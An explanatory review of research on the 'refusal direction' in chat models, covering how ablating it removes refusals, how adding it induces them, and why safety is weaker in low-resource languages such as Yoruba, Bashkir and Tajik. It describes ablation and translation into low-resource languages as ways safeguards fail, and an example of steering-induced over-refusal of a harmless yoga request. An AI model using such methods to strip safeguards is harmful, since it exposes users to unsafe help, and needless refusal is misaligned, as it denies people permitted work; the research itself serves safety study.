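# The refusal direction across languages, and steering as a way to transfer safety from English

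## Refusal inside a language model and the gap between languages

The refusal direction is a direction in a chat model's internal activity. The further the activity lies along it, the more likely the model is to decline a request. Researchers isolated it in 2024 with English prompts, and a direction computed from English also controls refusal in many other languages. Yet the same models decline harmful requests in English that they answer in some other languages, such as Yoruba. Researchers disagree about why, and about whether pushing a model's activity along the direction while it runs could transfer safety to languages that safety training has mostly left out.

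After its initial training on a very large amount of text, a language model continues whatever text it is given and does not refuse any request. Developers add refusal afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on sample conversations in which the assistant politely refuses harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. A model that refused everything would be safe but useless, so developers also watch for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

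Most of the material for this training is in English, and so are the standard tests. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025) cites a review of publicly available safety datasets in which all contained English and only two included a second language, Chinese. A team that tests only in English is unlikely to notice what its model does in Amharic. Shen and colleagues also found in 2024 that fine-tuning often helps more in high-resource languages, those with a lot of text available for training, than in low-resource ones.

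### Activations, directions and steering

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer in a stack then computes an update and adds it to the vector. One part of the update, called attention, draws on the vectors of earlier tokens, and the other part works on the token's own vector. After the last layer, the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token. The vector that is updated from layer to layer is called the activation (technically, the residual stream), and it typically holds a few thousand numbers in the models discussed here.

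Chat models also use a template that places markers after the user's text to show where the reply begins. At those markers, the model has processed the whole request but has not started its answer, so researchers usually read the activation there.

The simplest way to find what distinguishes harmful requests is to average. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts and average the activations at one layer and one token position, do the same with harmless prompts, and subtract:

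r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

This is the difference in means. Topic, length and wording vary from prompt to prompt, so their effects tend to average out, leaving whatever the harmful prompts share and the harmless ones lack. A prompt's projection score is how far its activation h lies along r. It equals the sum of the entry-by-entry products of h and r, divided by the length of r.

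In a toy example with invented figures, each of a model's activations consists of two numbers. Two harmful prompts give (5, 5) and (7, 3), with mean (6, 4). Two harmless prompts give (1, 2) and (3, 0), with mean (2, 1). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives r = (4, 3), which has length 5. The harmful prompts score 7 and 7.4, and the harmless ones score 2 and 2.4. The model refuses any prompt that scores above 5. A harmful prompt in a language with little training data has the activation (3, 2) and scores 3.6. This is higher than both harmless prompts but below 5, so the model answers it.

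Steering changes the activation while the model runs, without changing its weights. In its basic form, h becomes h + λr, where λ sets the strength. With λ = 0.5, the troublesome prompt moves to (5, 3.5) and scores 6.1, so the model refuses. The same change raises the harmless prompts to 4.5 and 4.9, and the model still answers them, though only just. At λ = 1 they would score 7 and 7.4, the same scores the harmful prompts started with, and the model would refuse them too.

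A score that separates harmful from harmless prompts may be a by-product that plays no part in what the model does. Researchers test for this with ablation, which removes the part of the activations that lies along the direction and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model then stops refusing, its refusals depended on the direction, and if it keeps refusing, they did not.

### One direction in English, and its complications

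In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran both tests on 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed the direction from English prompts. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. Removing the direction reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers. In a test on 100 harmless instructions, adding the direction led the models to start refusing. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga, giving as its reason that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful" and that the poses strain the body.

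Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. Their method computes many candidate directions across layers and token positions and keeps the one that works best. This shows that each model has at least one such direction, but not whether it has others.

Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging, and found cones containing infinitely many directions, each able to control refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark and study of multilingual safety, summarises that result and one by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who separated a harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

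In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. The categories cover different reasons for declining a request, such as that it is dangerous, is too vague, is beyond what the model can do, or treats the model as a person with a body. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, and several pairs were close to 0. Yet steering along any of the 11 had much the same effect. It increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, and the results differed mainly in the style of the refusal, from citing a policy to asking for missing context.

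When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests but still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the vague, unsupported or humanising ones. Refusal as a whole therefore has several components. A single direction is still a workable way to control refusals of harmful requests, even though it does not describe everything that happens when a model refuses.

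### Measuring refusal in many languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* that the English refusal direction largely carries over to other languages. To compare the same requests across languages, they built a dataset called PolyRefuse. They used Google Translate to translate Arditi and colleagues' English prompts into 13 languages: German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. They checked the translations by translating them back into English and comparing them with the originals. The test set has 572 harmful prompts per language.

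*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) extended the set to 23 languages, with 500 harmless test prompts in each. Developers seldom publish what their models trained on, so the paper classifies languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Languages with a share above 1% count as high-resource, and those below 0.1% as low-resource. Six of the 23 are low-resource: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

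Translated prompt sets keep the content the same across languages, but the prompts were not originally written in languages such as Khmer. A bad translation can obscure the harm in a request or make the request impossible to answer, which can make a model look safer than it is. This happened in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), where harmful answers increased by 28.6% in isiXhosa and 30.6% in isiZulu when human translations replaced machine translations.

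The replies number in the thousands, and another model nearly always classifies them. Arditi and colleagues could search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which works tolerably in English. Wang and colleagues translated each reply back into English and gave it to WildGuard, a classifier that labels replies as refusals or not. Back-translation can distort the meaning. Aziz and colleagues skipped it and had GPT-4o-mini, a general multilingual model, judge the replies. Its verdicts matched human ones on 92.5% of 600 examples. It mistook other replies for refusals more often than it missed refusals, so the true refusal rates are probably somewhat lower than the published ones.

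Other teams have tried to make automated judging easier or to avoid it. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) gives the judge the English original of each prompt, which at least removes doubt about what the user asked. For *AnchorRep* (2026), a defence that uses the refusal direction, researchers classified 1,200 English, Spanish and Chinese replies by hand, because models often refuse Spanish prompts in English and they considered automated judges unreliable on such replies.

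Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a larger joint check with government bodies from several countries, using more than 6,000 prompts translated into ten languages. According to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, automated judges' verdicts differed from those of human experts in several languages, most in Japanese and Telugu. The exercise's own report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), used the human verdict wherever the two differed.

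Even a perfect judge of refusal would not measure how often a model gives harmful help, because a model can fail to refuse and still give none. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful prompts in Yoruba, refuses 40, gives harmful help on 15, and answers the other 45 incoherently or off topic. Its compliance rate, the share of harmful prompts it does not refuse, is 60%, but it gave harmful help on 15% of all the prompts, or 25% of those it did not refuse. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), which covers Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, separates these quantities and adds a comprehension rate, since a model may score as safe only because it cannot understand the language.

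On PolyRefuse, Wang and colleagues measured compliance rates in Yoruba of 82.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, 74.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and 56.6% for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 1.9%, 9.6% and 0.4% in English. Refusal clearly breaks down in Yoruba, but compliance rates don't measure how much of what the models wrote would have been useful to anyone.

### How large the gap is now

Aziz and colleagues tested the same three models on their larger set. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in low-resource languages. In the low-resource group, Gemma refused 70.3%, Llama 32.5% and Qwen 28.8%. The models refused only 9.8% of harmless prompts in those languages on average, so their selectivity (the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones) was about 34 percentage points.

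Other tests of the same Llama model gave less severe results. In *Reasoning-Guided Translation*, it refused 97.5% of unsafe prompts in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) counted unsafe answers instead of missing refusals, and found none in 75 English prompts and 35 in 375 prompts (9.3%) across five other languages, including Swahili. The size of the gap varied between these tests, which used different languages, prompts and definitions of failure. Models can also differ between languages in how often they refuse harmless prompts. In *Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Qwen2.5-7B refused unsafe prompts at about the same rate in every language, but it refused 6.4% of harmless prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages.

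All three of these models date from 2024, and results for newer ones are mixed. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scored 14 models on 670 English prompts and on a four-language set of 2,680 prompts. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores on both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the other twelve scored an average of 0.03 lower on the four-language set, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, 0.12. Because that set includes the English prompts, these drops slightly understate the gap between English and the other languages. The joint exercise led by Singapore also found that safeguards tend to be slightly weaker outside English.

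Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, reports a much larger problem. The study tests ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages, and counts only prompts that a model handled safely in English. Translating those prompts produced unsafe answers in 21.9% of cases for the best model and 44.4% for the worst, averaged over languages. The failures are concentrated in certain language families, which are broadly the same for every model. The translations may account for part of that pattern, because machine translation also breaks down in the families with the most failures. But the differences between models remained under every control Migone applied. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), an earlier account of the project from a company that sells AI training data, found smaller gaps for Indo-European and Austronesian languages, and no effect of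 word order.

However, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found that 22 of the 61 closed-model configurations they tested were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. They collected 1.9 million responses in ten languages, and overall failure rates ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%. Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The team found that Grok had misunderstood the prompt in 2.2% of replies, so poor comprehension does not explain the difference.

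A configuration is a model at one of several sampling settings, which control how much randomness goes into its replies, and the 61 configurations come from 16 models. The 22 that did worse in English are all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict. On a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations did worse in English, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight of the Grok ones, so which models do worse in English depends partly on the prompts. Among open models, *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that Llama was also most vulnerable in English, whereas Olmo's failure rate rose from zero in English to 13.7% after translation.

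Migone's result and Zhang and colleagues' are compatible, mostly because the two studies compute different things. Here is an invented model that receives 100 harmful prompts in English and in Swahili:

| | Safe in Swahili | Unsafe in Swahili | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Unsafe in English | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Zhang and colleagues would compare 30% with 20% and call the model more vulnerable in English. Migone would look only at the top row, where 14 of 70 prompts turned unsafe, and report a bypass rate of 20%. That calculation leaves out the 24 prompts that became safe in translation. Such a rate cannot be negative, so it cannot show that a model is safer outside English.

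Chance raises the bypass rate further. A model that answered every prompt unsafely one time in five, in any language, would have no language gap, but a single round of testing would still give it a bypass rate of about 20%. When Migone's study estimated the same quantity in three different ways from the same responses, nine of the ten models changed rank, which shows how much the results depend on the conditioning. The rate measures how often a safeguard that held in English will fail after translation, which matters to developers, but it is a poor guide to whether one language is safer than another.

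The languages differ too. Zhang and colleagues had nine besides English, among them Chinese, Italian and Korean, while Migone's 78 are all low-resource.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to pull the causes of failure apart, with a statistical model borrowed from educational testing, where it separates the ability of a student from the difficulty of a question:

P(safe) = σ( α [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

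The function σ turns any number into a probability. θ is the general robustness of a configuration, and δ adjusts it for the language. Opposing these are three difficulty terms. β is the difficulty of the prompt in English, γ is the difficulty of the language for every model, and τ is the remaining difficulty specific to one prompt in one language. α sets how sharply a prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

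For the Grok models, δ was mostly positive, meaning they are somewhat safer outside English, though their safety in English is low. Large values of τ clustered in prompts about physical harms such as theft and weapons. Apart from a few badly mistranslated prompts, translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ. This is in some tension with Migone's confound, but machine translation is less reliable for many of Migone's languages than for Italian or Korean.

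Configurations that refused one kind of harm also tended to refuse the others, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as support for a single refusal direction. This support is weak, because a developer who trains carefully against one harm probably trains carefully against the rest, which would produce the same pattern without a shared direction inside the model. Researchers need a model's activations to test for a direction, and companies with closed models rarely let outsiders read them. Most of the evidence on refusal directions therefore comes from small open models such as Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

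## The case that one refusal direction serves all safety-aligned languages

Wang and colleagues tested two hypotheses on open models of this kind. The English-centric hypothesis is that a refusal direction computed from English prompts also controls refusal in other languages. The universal hypothesis is that a direction computed from any language the model handles well does the same. This second hypothesis is stronger because safety training is mostly in English, so a direction computed from Thai prompts could have been a weak copy of the English one, or a separate direction that controls refusal only in Thai.

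A shared refusal direction was plausible because speakers of every language refuse things, and earlier research had found that models represent many concepts similarly across languages. But models that refuse reliably in English often fail to refuse in other languages, so refusal might have been an exception. The results support a universal refusal direction, though only across safety-aligned languages, meaning those in which a model reliably refuses harmful prompts.

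### Compliance before any intervention

Wang and colleagues first measured how often three models complied with harmful prompts in each of the 14 languages of PolyRefuse. The table gives the compliance rates in per cent, ordered by Llama's results:

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| French | 2.3 | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Spanish | 2.4 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
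| Italian | 2.6 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Dutch | 3.0 | 16.1 | 1.7 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Russian | 3.8 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Arabic | 6.1 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
| Polish | 9.1 | 12.4 | 2.4 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Japanese | 25.0 | 22.2 | 5.4 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

Yoruba is an outlier in every column. Among the other languages, the amount of available text predicts safety poorly. Japanese has far more text online than Thai, yet Llama complied with 25.0% of harmful prompts in Japanese and 10.0% in Thai. Qwen comes from a Chinese company but complied more often in Chinese than in English.

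The table also shows that Wang and colleagues use the term "safety-aligned" loosely. They highlight compliance rates above 10%, and Qwen exceeds that in ten of the 14 languages, including German, Chinese and Thai. But they treat those three as safety-aligned for all the models. In practice, the label covers every language in the set except Yoruba.

### Removing the direction

Wang and colleagues computed a direction for a language by taking the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts, keeping only the harmful prompts that the model was inclined to refuse in that language. They then removed the direction from the model's activations and counted how many harmful prompts it still refused in each of the 14 languages.

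The first experiment removed the English refusal direction from models of several sizes in the Yi, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Compliance rose substantially in every model and every safety-aligned language, even in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, which had refused most consistently beforehand. In Yoruba, where Gemma-2-9B initially refused less than half of the prompts, compliance rose from 57% to 87%, so most of its refusals in Yoruba depended on a direction computed only from English. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B and found that compliance rose from 24.7% to 99.8% in Belarusian, though Bashkir and Tajik fit the hypothesis of a universal direction less well.

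A model might also stop refusing because the intervention has damaged it. Wang and colleagues checked for this in Llama-3.1-8B, using English. Removing the refusal direction cut the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 99% to 2%, while the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 68.5 to 68.0. They also tried removing two other directions, computed the same way at other places in the model. Removing one left the refusal rate at 100%, removing the other lowered it to 55%, and both removals damaged the model's general abilities more. The loss of refusal is therefore specific to the direction, at least in English. They do not report the same check for other languages.

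Some of the replies counted as compliance were harmless. In one Korean example, Gemma accepted a request for a demeaning campaign after the refusal direction was removed, but then wrote one with a positive message. Wang and colleagues say such cases are a fairly small share of the total.

The English results support only the English-centric hypothesis. To test the universal hypothesis, Wang and colleagues computed directions from German, Chinese and Thai, which belong to different language families and use different scripts, and removed each one separately from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. With any of the three removed, compliance approached or passed 90% across the safety-aligned languages. If Thai refusals had depended on a separate feature, removing the Thai direction would have left refusals in German and English largely intact. Removing any of the three directions also raised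 Gemma's compliance in Yoruba to over 90%.

An appendix tests directions from four more source languages, and those from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well. Llama complied with at least a quarter of harmful prompts in Japanese and Korean, so a language evidently does not need to be very safe to provide a usable direction, as long as the model refuses in it often enough.

The Yoruba direction transferred poorly, though somewhat better on Gemma, the model that refused most often in Yoruba. This fits the restriction to safety-aligned languages, but the poor transfer has two possible explanations. A model may have no proper refusal direction for Yoruba prompts, or it may have one that is hard to estimate because there are so few refused prompts to average.

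The universal hypothesis also has some support from a different kind of model. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) studied LLaDA-8B, which fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. They found that removing a direction computed from English or Chinese cut refusals in the other language to 3% or less.

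### Adding the direction

A developer would want the direction to produce refusals where they are missing, but removing it does not show that it can. Wang and colleagues therefore added directions computed from English, German and Thai to the activations of the same three models.

Adding any of the directions reduced compliance with harmful prompts to near zero in most languages. With the English direction, Gemma's compliance fell to 0% in most languages, but Yoruba was again an exception, falling only from 58% to 28%. (The 58% differs slightly from the 56.6% in the table.) The German and Thai directions also left more compliance in Yoruba than in other languages, by amounts that varied between models.

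Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal is hard to induce or remove in a language without safety alignment. Their results for Gemma suggest a milder conclusion. Adding the English direction halved compliance in Yoruba, and removing it eliminated most refusals, so the direction does affect Yoruba prompts, but not strongly enough on enough of them.

The test used only harmful prompts, so it could not detect the kind of over-refusal that Arditi and colleagues had produced in English. The results do not show whether a model steered this way could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

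### Parallel directions

A refusal direction computed from Thai prompts also controls refusal in German. Wang and colleagues argue that this happens because the refusal directions of different languages are roughly parallel, so removing or adding one has nearly the same effect as removing or adding another.

They measured this with cosine similarity. For two directions a and b, it is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by both lengths:

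cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

If a developer steers a model by adding λa to an activation, the activation's projection score along b rises by λ|a| cos(a, b). The rise equals the full length of the added vector, λ|a|, when the cosine is 1, 70% of that length when the cosine is 0.7, and zero when the cosine is 0.

For each pair of languages, Wang and colleagues compared the refusal direction of the first with the difference in means of the second, at every layer and at each of the markers that follow the user's text. In all three models, similarity was consistently high at the layer and marker that the first language's direction came from, and it peaked in the middle layers. The languages therefore have roughly the same direction at roughly the same point in the model's processing. The explanation depends on this, because an intervention aimed at one language would miss another that used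 the same direction at a different depth.

Wang and colleagues show these similarities as heat maps. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) report numerical values for a different model, Sarvam-30B, an open model built for English and the major Indian languages. They compared English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In the middle of the network, the differences in means had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages, and about 0.95 among the Indian languages.

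PolyRefuse's harmful and harmless prompts come from different English collections, so they differ in topic and phrasing as well as in harm. Translation carries the topic and phrasing differences into every language, which could make the differences in means look more alike across languages than the model's treatment of harm is. Kompella and Mahajan removed much of this problem by pairing each malicious prompt with a harmless one on a matching subject, and the directions were still nearly parallel.

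However, Kompella and Mahajan interpret what they measured as a harmfulness direction. They computed a separate refusal direction by comparing replies in which the model refused with replies in which it complied, and the two directions were almost at right angles. Their cosines therefore show that the model represents harm in much the same way across languages, which differs slightly from Wang and colleagues' claim about refusal. Wang and colleagues also distinguish the two, describing refusal as a step that follows the recognition of harm.

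If an activation were simply the sum of a part for the content and a part for the language, we would expect parallel directions. For example, the activation for "the capital of Canada" would be a vector for Ottawa plus a vector for English, and in Dutch only the language vector would change. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) tested this idea in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* with questions about capital cities. They blended the activations for the same fact in two languages and found that the models' accuracy stayed roughly between the accuracies for the two languages. This suggests that content and language are at least partly separable.

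Applied to refusal, the idea gives a short derivation. Let H be the average content of harmful prompts, S the average content of harmless ones, and ℓ the part that belongs to the language. Then:

(H + ℓ) − (S + ℓ) = H − S

The language part cancels, so the difference in means is the same in every language. In real models, the cancellation is only approximate. Schut and colleagues found that steering vectors for the same concept were similar across languages but kept a component specific to the language they came from.

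### What parallel directions leave open

Models refuse less often in some languages, but the refusal directions can still be parallel. A direction describes only how harmful prompts differ from harmless ones on average. It does not determine where either group lies in the model's activation space, and the model's behaviour depends on a prompt's position there.

In the toy example from the previous section, the English refusal direction is (4, 3) and the model refuses any prompt that scores above 5. Suppose that it also handles two other languages, A and B:

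| | Harmless average | Score | Harmful average | Score | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (2, 1) | 2.2 | (6, 4) | 7.2 | (4, 3) |
| Language A | (1, 0.5) | 1.1 | (3, 2) | 3.6 | (2, 1.5) |
| Language B | (−1, −1) | −1.4 | (3, 2) | 3.6 | (4, 3) |

All three differences in means point in the same direction, so the cosine between any two is 1. Yet the average harmful prompt scores 7.2 in English and 3.6 in the other two languages, and the model refuses it only in English.

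The cause is different in each case. In language A, harmful and harmless prompts are half as far apart as in English, so the model separates them less clearly. In language B, they are as far apart as in English, but the language part ℓ lowers every prompt's score. ℓ cancels when one average is subtracted from the other, but it remains in the score of each prompt.

Adding half of the English direction raises the average harmful prompt above the threshold in both languages and leaves the average harmless prompt below it. A shared direction can therefore help steer the model even in a language where it does not refuse on its own.

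Both patterns have counterparts in real models. In Sarvam-30B, the difference in means had a length of 37.4 for English and 22 to 25 for the Indian languages, a pattern that resembles language A. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Swahili in a Llama model that are closer to language B. The Swahili direction partly matched the English one (a cosine of 0.46), but the Swahili prompts had negative scores along it.

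Two languages can also have the same average and still differ in how many harmful prompts fall below the threshold, because an average does not show how widely individual prompts are scattered. Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English. The parallel directions are consistent with that explanation but do not establish it.

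### Shared concepts and the role of English

The universal hypothesis would be surprising if models processed each language separately. Research on other tasks suggests that they do not.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues examined Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English. They converted activations from the middle layers directly into words, which a model normally does only after the last layer. When Llama-2 translated the French word "fleur" into Chinese, the middle layers produced the English "flower", and the Chinese word became the most likely output only near the last layer. Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers represent concepts in a way that is closer to English than to other languages. They do not conclude that the model translates everything into English first.

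Schut and colleagues found a similar pattern when models wrote whole sentences, though it varied between models. When writing in Mandarin, Gemma-2-27B passed through the English equivalent for 71% of words, while Aya-23-35B, a model trained for 23 languages, did so for 41%. Nouns and verbs passed through English more often than grammatical words such as "the".

These studies compare activations, which does not prove that the model uses the shared representation. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Meanings Meet* by replacing activations during translation. In one example, a model is translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French, and they replace its activations with an average taken from translations of "mill" between other languages, such as Spanish to English and Polish to Russian. If the model then writes "moulin", the French for "mill", the inserted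 activations must have carried the concept without tying it to a language. In EuroLLM, a small European model, such swaps worked about as well as ordinary translation or better for most of the language pairs they tested.

Körner and colleagues repeated the test on 26 checkpoints from the model's pretraining. The shared concepts appeared early, but how well a language connected to them depended on the language and on its share of the training text. This may explain the results in Yoruba. A model may have one refusal direction that serves all languages, but prompts in a language that is rare in its training text may connect to that direction only weakly.

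Some evidence suggests that English also plays a part in refusal itself. Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Kompella and Mahajan found that it reasoned about prompts in Indian languages almost entirely in Latin script. By the middle layers, its activations already corresponded to English words such as "harmful". Wang and colleagues list the words that typically begin each model's refusals. Llama typically begins with "Ich" in German and "我" in Chinese, but with "I" for Yoruba prompts, presumably because it refuses them in English.

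Schut and colleagues found that English steering vectors worked best even when the model was writing in another language, which might seem to favour the English-centric hypothesis over the universal one. Wang and colleagues, however, found German, Chinese and Thai directions to be about as effective as the English one. The tasks differed, because Schut and colleagues were steering models to write about a chosen topic rather than to refuse or comply. A difference between Wang and colleagues' directions would also be hard to detect, because nearly every direction they tried pushed compliance close to its maximum or minimum.

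The two findings can both be true. Safety training, which is mostly in English, may have created the refusal direction in a part of the model that represents other languages similarly to English. A direction computed from another language, such as German or Thai, would then recover the same mechanism and could be used to control refusal, provided that enough prompts in that language trigger it. None of the experiments tracked the refusal direction during safety training, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

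### Limits of the evidence

Wang and colleagues tested only fourteen languages, eight of them Indo-European. They caution that transfer may depend on how much of a language a model saw in training, and that their findings may not extend to languages with extremely little data. They can hardly test this, because Yoruba is the only clearly low-resource language in their set. Yoruba is also the only language they treat as unsafe, so their experiments cannot separate the effects of scarce data from those of weak safety alignment.

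All the non-English prompts are machine translations. When Wang and colleagues translated the harmful ones back into English, the results scored 91.4 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to the originals for Dutch and 72.4 for Yoruba, the lowest score among the languages they list. Some of the unusual results for Yoruba may therefore come from prompts that no longer express the original request clearly.

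The models are open and fairly small, and the three that Wang and colleagues studied most closely have 7 to 9 billion parameters. A larger model with more multilingual safety training might use the same refusal direction for more languages, or it might refuse in ways that a single direction does not capture.

Wang and colleagues did not build or test a defence either. They suggest that future work should separate harmful from harmless prompts more clearly inside the model, but they don't propose a method for doing so.

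## The case that universality is a matter of degree

Ivanova's main objection to the universal hypothesis is that Wang and colleagues tested only one clearly low-resource language, Yoruba. A footnote in their paper presents Polish and Thai as mid- or low-resource, but far more text and software exist for both than for Yoruba. So the Yoruba direction may have transferred poorly because of something particular to Yoruba or something that affects low-resource languages in general.

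To find out, Ivanova translated PolyRefuse into three more languages, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B. Belarusian is closely related to Russian. Bashkir is a Turkic language spoken in Russia, with many Russian loanwords. Tajik is largely intelligible to Persian speakers but uses the Cyrillic script.

| Language | First-language speakers | Resource class | Compliance rate (%) | Silhouette score |
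|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 380 million | 5 | 4.9 | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 5.1 million | 3 | 24.7 | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 47 million | 2 | 61.5 | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 1.1 million | 1 | 87.9 | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 8.4 million | 1 | 92.0 | 0.065 |

The resource class runs from 0 to 5 and reflects how much data exists for building language technology. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how compact and well separated the activation clusters for harmful and harmless prompts are. The model separates the two kinds of prompt best in English and worst in Bashkir and Tajik, where it also refuses least.

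Bashkir and Tajik extend the test to languages with less data than Yoruba. Belarusian adds less because it is in class 3, like Thai, and its compliance rate is close to Llama's in Japanese and Korean. Directions from those two languages still transferred well. Ivanova calls Belarusian "partially aligned" and Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba "strongly misaligned".

### Correcting for refusals that were never there

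Ivanova computed a refusal direction from each of English, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, removed each direction in turn, and measured compliance with harmful prompts in all four languages. Compliance rates after removal can mislead without the rates from before. The model complied with 92.0% of Tajik prompts both before and after Ivanova removed the Tajik direction, so the high rate afterward doesn't show a loss of refusal.

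She therefore corrects for the ceiling:

Δ = (after − before) / (1 − before)

Here "before" and "after" are compliance rates written as fractions. The denominator is the share of prompts that the model initially refused, so Δ is the share of those refusals that disappeared. Δ is 1 if all of them disappeared, 0 if nothing changed, and negative if the model refused more often than before.

Removing the Belarusian direction raised compliance in Bashkir from 0.879 to 0.895. Dividing that change by the initial refusal rate gives Δ = 0.016 / 0.121 = 0.13. Removing the Bashkir direction instead lowered compliance from 0.879 to 0.722, so Δ = −0.157 / 0.121 = −1.30. In a test set of 572 prompts, the model refused about 69 in Bashkir before either direction was removed, about 60 without the Belarusian direction, and about 159 without the Bashkir one.

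The next table gives the compliance rate after each removal in per cent, with Δ in brackets:

| Direction computed from | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.8 (1.00) | 99.8 (1.00) | 97.7 (0.81) | 99.1 (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 93.2 (0.93) | 95.5 (0.94) | 89.5 (0.13) | 96.5 (0.56) |
| Bashkir | 5.9 (0.01) | 43.9 (0.25) | 72.2 (−1.30) | 84.6 (−0.91) |
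| Tajik | 33.2 (0.30) | 71.9 (0.63) | 88.6 (0.06) | 92.0 (0.00) |

The largest variation is in how well each language's direction works. The English direction works on every language tested, and the Belarusian one works well on all but Bashkir. The Bashkir and Tajik directions do much worse, even on their own languages. But the model's few refusals in those two languages depend heavily on the English direction, since removing it eliminated 81% of them in Bashkir and 89% in Tajik.

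The correction magnifies chance differences when it divides by a small number of refusals. Ivanova describes the Belarusian direction's effect on Bashkir as weak but positive, yet the 95% confidence interval for compliance after removal runs from 86.9% to 92.1%, which includes the starting rate of 87.9%. The corresponding range for Δ is −0.08 to 0.35.

The scale of Δ is also lopsided. It cannot exceed 1, but in Bashkir it could fall to about −7 if the model refused everything, so −1.30 makes the 16-point increase in refusals look larger than it is. The increase is still too large to be chance. Removing the direction more than doubled refusals, so the direction does affect the model's output in Bashkir, although Ivanova treats the result as a failure to transfer. The direction may point partly the wrong way, or removing it may have garbled some replies that WildGuard then counted as refusals.

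### What the table says about the strongly misaligned languages

Ivanova concludes that universality is "graded rather than binary", which fits these results. However, her own table contradicts her stronger claim that, once the ceiling is taken into account, directions from strongly misaligned languages do not reliably influence refusal in any language tested.

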